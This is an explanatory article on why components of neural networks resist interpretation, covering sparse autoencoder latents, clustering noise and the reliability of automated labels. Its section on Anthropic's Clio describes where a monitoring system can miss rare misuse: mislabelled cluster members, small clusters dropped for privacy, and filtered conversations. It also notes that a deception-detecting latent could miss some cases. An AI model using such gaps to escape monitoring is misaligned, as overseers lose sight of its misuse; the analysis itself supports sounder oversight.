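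COSMIC appears to flag doubtful signatures instead of deleting them. It marks SBS48 as a possible artefact because the samples in which COSMIC records it later turned out to have poor sequencing data. SBS46 has the same label, and COSMIC notes that it was common in colorectal data released before 2013. Boysen and colleagues point out that some possible artefacts may be genuine but come from a single small group of patients. COSMIC has also revised other entries without removing them, for example by splitting SBS17 into SBS17a and SBS17b.

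It is hard to tell how often signatures of unknown cause are later explained, because the COSMIC catalogue does not keep old versions of its cause labels, according to Rozen Lab (2026), which maintains software for using the catalogue. Researchers can download old profiles but can't easily reconstruct which signatures had known causes at the time.

Neural network researchers could adopt much of this record-keeping, but they would find it harder to accumulate evidence. A mutational signature recurs in different people's tumours, so researchers can test it on each new group of patients. But a factor belongs to one network, and other networks have different neurons, so researchers would first have to match factors between networks. They can, however, change a network's activations and observe the result, while cancer researchers can't change a patient's past mutations.

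### Counting factors or counting data

The number of unexplained factors doesn't show how much of the data they account for. SBS5 is a single entry in COSMIC, and its cause is still unknown, although according to COSMIC it increases with age in most cancers and normal cells. *Mutational landscape of normal breast tissues adjacent to invasive breast cancer* attributed 58–60% of the mutations to SBS5 and 21–23% to SBS54, a possible artefact. It attributed 18–19% to SBS1, the only one of these signatures with an established cause.

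One of the three signatures in that study had an explanation, but that signature accounted for less than a fifth of the mutations. Similarly, if researchers explained 30 of the 36 factors in one of AlphaZero's blocks, the other six could still account for most of the activity. A study that reports how many factors it explained should therefore also report how much those factors contribute to the reconstruction.

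## Why do some learned latents resist explanation?

A latent can be hard to explain because the model represents something complicated, because the SAE divided the activations arbitrarily, or because the reader looked for the wrong kind of meaning. Arbitrary division is the best documented of the three. It also produces latents that look easy to explain but don't mean what they appear to mean.

### Latents that are active most of the time

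Most latents are active on a small fraction of tokens, but some, called dense latents, are active on 10–50% of them. If a latent is active on a third of all text, looking for what those texts have in common reveals little. Some researchers therefore treated dense latents as defects and changed the training to suppress them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are by-products of training. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Training for longer did not reduce their number. Dense latents therefore reflect something present in the activations.

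The test doesn't show that each dense latent corresponds to one thing in the model. The latents could span the same subspace as the model's own dense directions without matching those directions individually, and removing the subspace would still eliminate the latents. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Latent values can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents for a quantity that can take either sign. It records +3 as a 3 on one latent and −3 as a 3 on the other. If the quantity is positive on half of all tokens, each latent is active about half the time. Anyone who tries to explain one latent alone sees only the quantity's positive values or only its negative ones.

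Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain, mostly in Gemma 2 2B, into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Steering changes the topic of the model's continuation |
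| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Removing some of them changes how confident the predictions are |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts activity fairly well in early layers |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

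Some of these latents had seemed meaningless because readers looked at what activates them instead of how they affect the output. The tokens that activate a nullspace latent have no obvious pattern, but its effect on the output can be measured. Alphabet latents are likewise easier to recognise from the tokens they promote than from the preceding text.

Context-binding latents violate the assumption that a latent has the same meaning in every text. In one text, a pair of these latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model towards one latent or the other and asked a language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text,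 but in 53–80% when they came from other texts. A fixed label for such a latent would be right in one text and wrong in another. These latents may still have a general meaning that is too abstract for the judge to recognise.

More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained. The removal test can show that such a latent reflects real activity, but not whether that activity is a single complicated property or a mixture. Even the latents in the principal-component class are explained only geometrically, since they reconstruct a known direction but are generally hard to interpret.

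### One direction, endless sets of latents

Massive activations, the extreme values described earlier, can put nearly all the variance along one direction. That direction is well defined, but an SAE can build it from many different sets of latents. Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (6, 0). A single latent with direction (1, 0) and value 6 reproduces it. So do two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with value 5, because their second entries cancel. A top-k SAE limits how many latents are active but not how large their values are, so its training objective does not favor the single latent as long as both options fit within the limit.

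The set of latents a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depends on its random starting values. Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned latents "tiles" and found 38 to 106 of them in each of ten models, about 1% of the latents in use. At most 2.6% of tiles had a close counterpart in a second training run.

Tiles are few, but they make up most of the latents ranked as most important. In five of the ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. A researcher who started with the most important latents in these models would therefore spend most of their effort on latents peculiar to one run.

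Changing the method largely solves this problem, which suggests that the method caused it. In the example above, a penalty on latent values would favour the single latent, because 6 is less than 5 + 5. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also raised the share, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

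People using an existing dictionary can check how closely each latent aligns with the dominant direction. Excluding latents whose squared cosine with that direction was at least 0.01 removed only 0.7–3.9% of the latents in use, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred.

### Latents that miss cases

A latent can also have an obvious meaning but fail to activate on some cases it seems to cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It happens when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE's "short" latent can carry the first-letter information while its "starts with S" latent stays off for that word.

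Shi and colleagues give a construction with two features that shows why training rewards this. Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The activation is w₁ for other words starting with S, w₁ + w₂ for "short", and zero for everything else. The SAE has two latents:

f₁(x) = max(0, (w₁ − δw₂)·x), with decoder direction w₁

f₂(x) = max(0, w₂·x), with decoder direction w₂ + δw₁.

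The number δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). For "short", the latent values are 1 − δ and 1, so the copy is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂.

The δ terms cancel, and the copy is perfect whatever δ is. The other two activations don't involve w₂, so their copies are perfect too. The average of the latent values, which the sparsity penalty is proportional to, is

p₁ + (2 − δ)p₂,

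where p₁ is the frequency of the other S words and p₂ the frequency of "short". If these are 20% and 5%, full absorption lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.25:

| Input | Latent values when δ = 0 | Latent values when δ = 1 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another S word | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Any other word | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The second decoder direction has grown longer, which real SAEs usually prevent. If its length must be 1, its latent needs a value of √2 at full absorption, and the average is 0.27, still below 0.30.

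The construction shows that absorption lowers the penalty, but not that training an SAE would produce it. Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data containing four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbing solution when one feature could occur only alongside another.

They then found an example in an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its activations are correct with the share of S words it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. Yet it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could read the first letter from the activation. A latent for variants of "short" activated instead. The second latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main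 latent's was, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed roughly as much of that direction.

Deleting the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, deleting the latent had no significant effect. The model therefore had the first-letter information and used it, so the failure came from the SAE. This failure can occur without superposition, since the two directions in the construction don't overlap.

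The reconstruction error can therefore miss part of the remainder. In the construction, the error is zero, replacing the activations with their reconstruction doesn't worsen the model's performance, and every path runs through a latent. The labels "starts with S" and "short" would still be inaccurate, even though a reader could think they fully explained the dictionary. The first would wrongly predict that its latent fires on "short", and the second would omit that its latent also carries information about the first letter. Similarly, someone relying on a latent to detect deception could miss particular kinds of deception.

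Researchers can find these gaps by comparing a latent with a probe trained on labelled examples, as Chanin and colleagues did, but only for concepts they already have in mind. They may also be able to find gaps without labels by comparing the direction that activates a latent with the direction it writes. In the construction, the cosine between these two directions falls from 1 to 0.71 for both latents as δ goes from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for such asymmetry but note that it could have other causes.

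It is uncertain how common absorption is. Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model SAE they tested, and average rates on the first-letter task reached about 35%. Rates were higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. These figures depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand. They consider the measure an underestimate, since it counts only cases in which the main latents do not activate at all and a single other latent dominates. The measure also covers only spelling and stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information to another token.

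### Splitting one concept, or combining several

Larger dictionaries often split a broad latent into narrower ones. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. This split is harmless because both latents are easy to recognise.

Splitting can also be arbitrary. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found a simple binary property, which of two positions a name occupied, split across at least ten latents. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme, so someone examining one of them would find no meaning in it, although the property is easy to state.

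The sparsity penalty can also favour latents that combine concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but only one needs to be active if there are nine latents, one for each combination. A large dictionary may therefore learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

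To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

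The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. The other 45% is unexplained, so the result doesn't show that latents consist entirely of simpler parts. It also doesn't show that the model builds "Einstein" from those parts, because the meta-SAE analyses the dictionary's directions, not the model's activity. To test that, a researcher would have to change one part, such as "Germany", and see whether the model's answers about Einstein changed accordingly.

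Some new latents in a larger dictionary capture information that a smaller one missed, rather than recombining its latents. An SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", with no close match in an SAE half its size. When that latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

A dictionary that is too small can merge features that tend to occur together, which Shi and colleagues call hedging. The merged latent may look muddled, but it would be accurate if the model itself also stores those features together. The reconstruction can't show whether it does, so researchers need an experiment that varies one feature without the other and checks whether the model treats them differently.

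### Same data, different latents

Many latents depend on the SAE's random initialization. EleutherAI trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 latents, on the same layer of the small model Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Only about 53% of latents were shared. The later paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports 42% for two SAEs of the same size on the same layer, and 30% for much larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B.

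Many unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single dictionary therefore misses concepts that another run would have found. Training more SAEs recovers some of these concepts, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in the other eight.

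EleutherAI first suspected that feature splitting and absorption were the causes. Paulo and Belrose now doubt that absorption is the main cause, because allowing fewer active latents increases absorption but makes two training runs agree more.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent recurs. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

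This is compatible with Delisle and Tan's finding that the most important latents were the least likely to recur, because their result concerns the extreme top of the ranking, which about 1% of latents dominate. Across all latents, they too found a weak tendency for important ones to recur more.

The unstable latents spanned largely the same subspace across runs, even though individual ones seldom recurred. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs describe the same space with different axes. They tested this on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 features that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

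If this explanation is right, researchers may need to explain the whole subspace rather than ask what one such latent means. That could be hard, because the unstable latents in GPT-2 had an effective number of dimensions of roughly 450 to 500, or 59–65% of the activation's 768. Subspaces this large would overlap somewhat between runs by chance, but the main directions from one run described another run's unstable latents nearly as well as that run's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the artificial data show how instability can arise, not that every unstable latent arises this way.

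Instability also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents (0.3%), but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for top-k SAEs with a similar number of active latents. A team that wants latents to recur may have to accept a larger reconstruction error.

Some instability is a sign that training stopped too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small model that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000. When the error levelled off, the latents agreed across runs no better than random directions. But longer training doesn't remove all instability. In the GPT-2 study, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

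Training a second SAE is therefore a useful check on an unexplained latent. If the latent recurs, the first run's random start is unlikely to have caused it. If only its subspace recurs, the model probably has structure there that the SAE divided arbitrarily. The check also helps with latents that seem clear. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automated descriptions of the latents could still score well, but few latents recurred.

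### Latents that are never active

Dead latents have no explanation because they don't activate. They are a failure of training, so their number measures how much of the SAE is wasted, not how much of the model is hard to interpret. Developers often revive them by adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the SAE's current error, which pushes them towards whatever the active latents leave out.

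A latent that looks dead may just activate rarely. Gerasimov and colleagues counted a latent as dead after more than 20 batches without activity, or about 164,000 tokens. By that rule, a latent for something that occurs once in a million tokens would usually count as dead, and only a much larger sample of text can distinguish it from a latent that never activates.

Resetting dead latents can also distort the check for recurrence. When Liu reset them during training, agreement between runs jumped to 0.888 after 10 passes through the data, then fell below the level reached without resetting. Comparing the SAEs at the peak would have made their latents look reproducible.

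## What happens to points and groups that clustering cannot place?

K-means assigns every point to a group, even points that fit none of them well. Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN leave some points out as noise, and researchers can count these. Several studies of neural networks used methods that assign every point. The remainder in those studies is harder to see because it consists of groups without a clear meaning and members that don't fit an otherwise clear group.

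### Ten points, two methods

Suppose ten measurements on a line are 1, 2, 3, 6, 8, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 20. With two groups, k-means looks for the split with the smallest total squared distance from the points to their group averages. The best split is 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 (average 4) and 11, 12, 13, 14, 20 (average 14). Every point is in a group, so a paper could report that the data are 100% clustered.

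A simple density rule joins points no more than 1 apart and keeps groups of at least three. On the same data, it gives two clusters (1, 2, 3 and 11, 12, 13, 14) and marks 6, 8 and 20 as noise, so 70% of the points are clustered and 30% are noise.

The three misfits (6, 8 and 20) also distort the k-means groups by pulling the group averages away from the other seven points. The misfits contribute 56 of the total squared distance of 84. The other seven points contribute 28, but they would contribute only 7 if the two groups contained only those seven.

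The share of noise depends on the settings. If the joining distance rises to 3, the points from 1 to 14 merge into one group and only the point at 20 is left over, so noise falls to 10% but the two clear groups are lost. If the distance falls below 1, all ten points are noise. HDBSCAN looks for groups that persist over a range of distances instead of using one fixed distance, but the user still chooses the minimum group size.

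### Families and clusters of neurons

In 2020 Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI sorted the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, by hand into families that seemed to detect similar things. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a summary of the work, 85% of the filters in the first layer belong to two families, which detect edges at particular angles and contrasts between colours. The other 15% or so belong to neither family.

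Later layers had more families and also more neurons that were hard to describe. Some seemed to be on the way to detecting an animal's body parts but still responded to many other things.

A category for miscellaneous neurons makes the remainder visible, as a noise label does, but its size depends on how broadly people define the families. The OpenAI researchers suspected that some of their families were real and regarded many others as categories of convenience. They also spent only a few minutes on many neurons, so some may be in a family they don't fit well. Researchers who later trained SAEs on the same network found that at least some of the previously uninterpretable neurons help represent interpretable features. They also found curve detectors missing from the best-studied family.

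Automatic methods often have no miscellaneous category. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, described each neuron by its correlations with the network's inputs and outputs, then merged neurons step by step until all of them were in one cluster. Each step merges the two clusters for which

(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × ‖c₁ − c₂‖²

is smallest, where n₁ and n₂ are the clusters' sizes and c₁ and c₂ their averages. This rule absorbs isolated neurons easily. Merging two clusters of 50 neurons at distance d costs 25d². Adding a single neuron to a cluster of 50 costs about the squared distance between them, so the neuron can be five times as far away for the same cost.

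Watanabe could detect little effect from some of the resulting clusters. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, one of 16 clusters had correlations below 0.2 with every output. The same was true of one of 12 clusters in a network that predicts vegetable prices, and Watanabe concluded that this cluster did not significantly affect the prediction. Weak correlations are limited evidence for this, because a group of neurons can affect the outputs in combination with other groups without correlating strongly with any output by itself.

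Deleting the neurons is a more direct test, but it needs a control, since removing almost any large group does some damage. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) therefore compares clusters with random groups of neurons. It measures how far overall accuracy falls after each deletion and how unevenly the damage is spread across the image classes. For both measures, a value above 1 means that real clusters show a larger effect than random groups on average. If deleting a cluster lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points and deleting random groups lowers it by 3.9, the cluster matters little more to overall accuracy than a random group does.

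### Which clusters of latents turned out to mean something?

An SAE may use many latents to represent one curved feature, such as the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such features by clustering latents with similar directions, then reconstructing activations from one cluster's latents at a time and plotting the result.

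In GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters and looked at roughly 500 of them. Their main figure shows three clusters, in which days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century form circles. They also scored all 1,000 clusters on how hard each one's activity was to split into simpler parts. The weekday, year and month clusters ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, so 25 clusters that are not in the main figure scored higher than the month cluster. An appendix plots the highest-ranked clusters. Under another way of combining the scores, the month cluster fell to 105th.

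For the larger model Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues used a method that can leave latents out. They linked each of 65,536 latents to its two nearest neighbours and deleted every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This produced about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 latents each, not counting latents that lost all their links. They inspected roughly 2,000 clusters and found two circles, one for days and one for months, but no other obviously interesting features that clearly needed more than one dimension.

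They were unsure why they had not found more such features. They might have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, the features might have more than two dimensions, the clustering might have missed them, or few might exist. These explanations have different consequences for the remainder. If few such features exist, most of the clusters contain nothing of this kind to find. If the features have more dimensions, a researcher could see one in a two-dimensional plot and not recognise it.

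The result here also depends on the threshold. The researchers found that all the latents joined one cluster when the threshold was low enough, and that every latent stood alone when it was high enough. The weekday cluster appeared only in between, although over a reasonably wide range.

Individual points can fit poorly even in the clearest groups. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) reports measurements on excerpts of ordinary text that end in a weekday. Activations for the same weekday were scattered with a typical radius of 0.65, in units where the ring has radius 1 and neighbouring weekdays are 0.90 apart. If the scatter were an even Gaussian cloud, about a third of the activations would lie closer to another weekday's average than to their own, so assigning every activation to the nearest average would give that third the wrong weekday. Part of the scatter may come from the preceding text, which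 could shift all seven weekdays in the same way.

### Odd conversations in Clio

AI companies also cluster conversations to learn how people use their models, and an unusual conversation may be the one that matters. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system. A language model summarises each conversation, a small neural network turns the summary into a vector of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the vectors.

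Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well because kinds of conversation blend into one another instead of forming separate clumps. A density-based method could have trouble with such data, as in the example above, where a longer joining distance merged nearly everything. The researchers tried HDBSCAN for arranging the clusters into a hierarchy, but got better results with Claude, Anthropic's language model.

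Claude also names the clusters. It sees 50 random summaries from a cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it, then writes a name of at most ten words. The instructions ask for a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two, so unusual conversations have little influence on it. They may also be missing from the sample. If 3 of a cluster's 1,000 conversations concern something else, the sample has only a 14% chance of including any of them.

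The next step also has no category for leftovers. Claude must assign every cluster to the best available higher-level group, even when several could fit. In a test on artificial conversations, many questions about geopolitics ended up in a group called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

The researchers reviewed 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters by hand. Titles were accurate for 99% of clusters from random conversations and 96% of those from conversations that safety systems had flagged. On average, 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there. For example, a request to analyse a stock was placed under business case studies.

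They also ran Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It recovered the correct category, out of 20 broad ones, 94% of the time. On a similar set about harmful topics, with 18 categories, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of this drop to overlapping categories and to lower-quality test conversations, which models did not readily write.

An error rate of 3% matters little when describing common uses but much more when looking for rare ones. In a sample of a million conversations, about 30,000 would be under names that don't clearly fit. A form of misuse that occurred 300 times could be among them without noticeably changing any result.

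To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of whether Clio's output can leak private information, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. A rare topic can therefore disappear because k-means gives it a cluster of its own that is too small to keep. It can also disappear into a larger cluster, whose name will probably describe something else.

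For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum size and lets a few authorised staff see the results. This addresses only the first problem. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because that number could reveal how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

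Anthropic says it has since run a pilot in which outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used Clio to study roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. It renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

Some conversations may be missing before the clustering starts. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic first removed fewer than 5% of conversations because they broke its usage policies. All the published percentages describe what remained. If Anthropic had removed 5% and a topic made up 10% of the rest, that topic's share of the original conversations could have been anywhere from 9.5% to 14.5%. The range would be wide for topics common among the removed conversations, which are probably the ones that concern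 safety researchers most.

*CALLIOPE* (2026), which presents an alternative to Clio, includes an automated check on whether the members of a cluster share a theme. A language model receives several summaries from one cluster and one from an unrelated cluster, and has to identify the intruder. The test is better at exposing clusters with no common theme than at exposing a few misfits. If 3% of a cluster's members don't belong and each trial uses four members, only about 11% of trials include a misfit. The model may still identify the intruder in those trials, so the score could stay high.

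### Moving leftovers to the nearest group

Researchers who use a density-based method can still end up with complete coverage by assigning each noise point to the nearest group afterwards. In the example with ten points, the two dense groups have averages of 2 and 12.5. The point 6 is nearer to the first, while 8 and 20 are nearer to the second:

| Method | Low group | High group | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
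| K-means | 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 | 11, 12, 13, 14, 20 | none |
| Density rule | 1, 2, 3 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 6, 8, 20 |
| Density rule, then nearest group | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 8, 11, 12, 13, 14, 20 | none |

K-means puts the point 8 in the low group, but reassignment moves it to the high group, so its membership depends more on the procedure than on the data.

Reassignment also changes what a study would report about the groups. The high group grows from 40% of the data to 60%, although the two added points don't resemble its original four members. If the group's label fits only those four, it is now right for 67% of the group. The average squared distance from the group's centre rises from 1.25 to 13.3, so a tight group now looks spread out. Anyone who later tried to explain that spread would mostly be explaining the two added points.

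Reassignment most affects claims about what the data don't contain. Before it, a researcher who had read both groups and found nothing dangerous could say so about 70% of the points, and the other 30% would be an obvious place to look next. Afterwards, the same reading appears to cover every point. Reassignment can still be reasonable when a later step needs a group for every point, as long as the study reports the original noise share and keeps the reassigned points marked. Readers can easily check which concepts were unclustered in the study of Gemma-2-2B described earlier, because it left them as dashes in a table.

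## How confident can a researcher be in a component's label?

Researchers can measure the average quality of a dictionary's labels fairly reliably, but the score for any one label can change a lot when they draw new examples. Even a label with a consistently high score may describe something the network never learned or doesn't use.

### How a latent gets its label

Large dictionaries have too many latents for people to label by hand, so language models usually do it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of the procedure. For each latent, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly, from which GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description such as "math expressions". They then assembled 100 test passages, half of which activated the latent. A second instance of GPT-4o-mini received only the description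 and the test passages, and predicted which passages activated the latent. The score was the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5.

Three versions of the prediction task are common:

| Score | What the second model predicts | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the latent is active on each token | Correlation with the real values, from −1 to 1 |
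| Detection | Whether a passage contains any token that activates the latent | How well the predictions separate the two kinds of passage (0.5 is chance) |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in a passage are ones that activate the latent | As for detection |

Suppose a latent is active on the word "bank" in texts about money, and its description is "financial text". The description would do well on detection but poorly on fuzzing, because it doesn't identify the word.

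Test sets that are half activating passages make descriptions look more precise than they are. Suppose the second model correctly classifies 90% of activating passages and 90% of the others, and the latent is active in 1% of ordinary passages. Out of 1,000 ordinary passages, the model would pick 9 of the 10 that activate the latent, but also 99 of the 990 that don't, so only 8% of its picks would be right. Random non-activating passages are also easy to rule out. If a latent responds only to Supreme Court citations, the description "legal text" can still score well because few random passages concern the law.

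### Testing a latent without a description

A low score can mean that the latent has no clear meaning or that the description is bad. Intruder tests, like the one described earlier for clusters of conversations, avoid the problem of bad descriptions because they don't use any. Chang and colleagues introduced them in 2009 for topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. People had to spot the word in a list that came from another topic.

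In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the test to SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Each question showed four passages that activated a latent and one that did not, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose answered questions about 56 latents themselves and were right 65% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, though the latents were usually somewhat easier for people to interpret than for the model.

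The human score for one latent is imprecise because it comes from only 10 to 20 questions on average. With ten questions and a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. Passing the test shows only that the passages have something recognisable in common. A researcher who wants to use the latent still has to work out what that is, and could get it wrong.

In another version of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. A label based on the strongest examples may therefore not fit the weaker ones.

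### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (accepted at ICLR 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good scores require a trained network. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B both to describe 100 latents from each SAE and to answer the fuzzing test. In the larger models, latents from the random and trained networks scored similarly, but the gap was wider in the smallest models.

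In another control, the researchers gave each token a fresh random input vector every time it occurred, and scores fell to near chance. This shows that the earlier scores depended on each token keeping the same vector. In an ordinary random network, a word such as "watermelon" always enters as the same vector, so later layers still carry information about which word it was. An SAE can learn a latent for that word, and a language model can easily describe the latent.

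Descriptions of latents from random networks may be accurate, but they describe the input text, not anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that these latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract properties. The average score did not reflect this difference.

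Tests with known answers can distinguish trained networks from ones with random weights. Shi and colleagues describe a study of SAEs trained on a chess-playing language model, where the state of the board is known. A score for how well individual latents identified properties of the board was 0.48 for the trained model and 0.11 for one with random weights. Linear probes reached 0.98 on the trained model, so the SAEs also missed much of what it represented.

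### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but randomised part of the SAE. In one control they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and in another they did the same to the encoder directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" control, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. They trained the rest of the SAE as usual.

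The headline result was an interpretability score of 0.87 for the controls, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. For one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the other measures were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Finding a known concept with one latent | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
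| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with the best control on each measure, giving 0.69 against 0.72 for finding concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The two comparisons use different controls, and no single control came that close on both. Across the layers and models tested with three random seeds, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on finding concepts and 20 of 30 on editing.

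Shi and colleagues point out that these controls still contain trained parts. A label describes when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder. With a frozen decoder, training can still adjust the encoder until a latent responds to a recognisable set of texts. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

The soft-frozen decoder also leaves latents considerable freedom to learn. Suppose a latent starts in direction w₀, at right angles to the direction f of a feature in the network. The direction 0.8w₀ + 0.6f has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with w₀, which meets the constraint, yet its cosine similarity with f is 0.6. Random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles to almost any given feature, so training could bring each latent about this close to one. Tightening the limit to 0.95 would reduce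 the possible similarity to about 0.31. When Korznikov and colleagues did this, the score for finding concepts fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, so the extra freedom doesn't explain most of that result.

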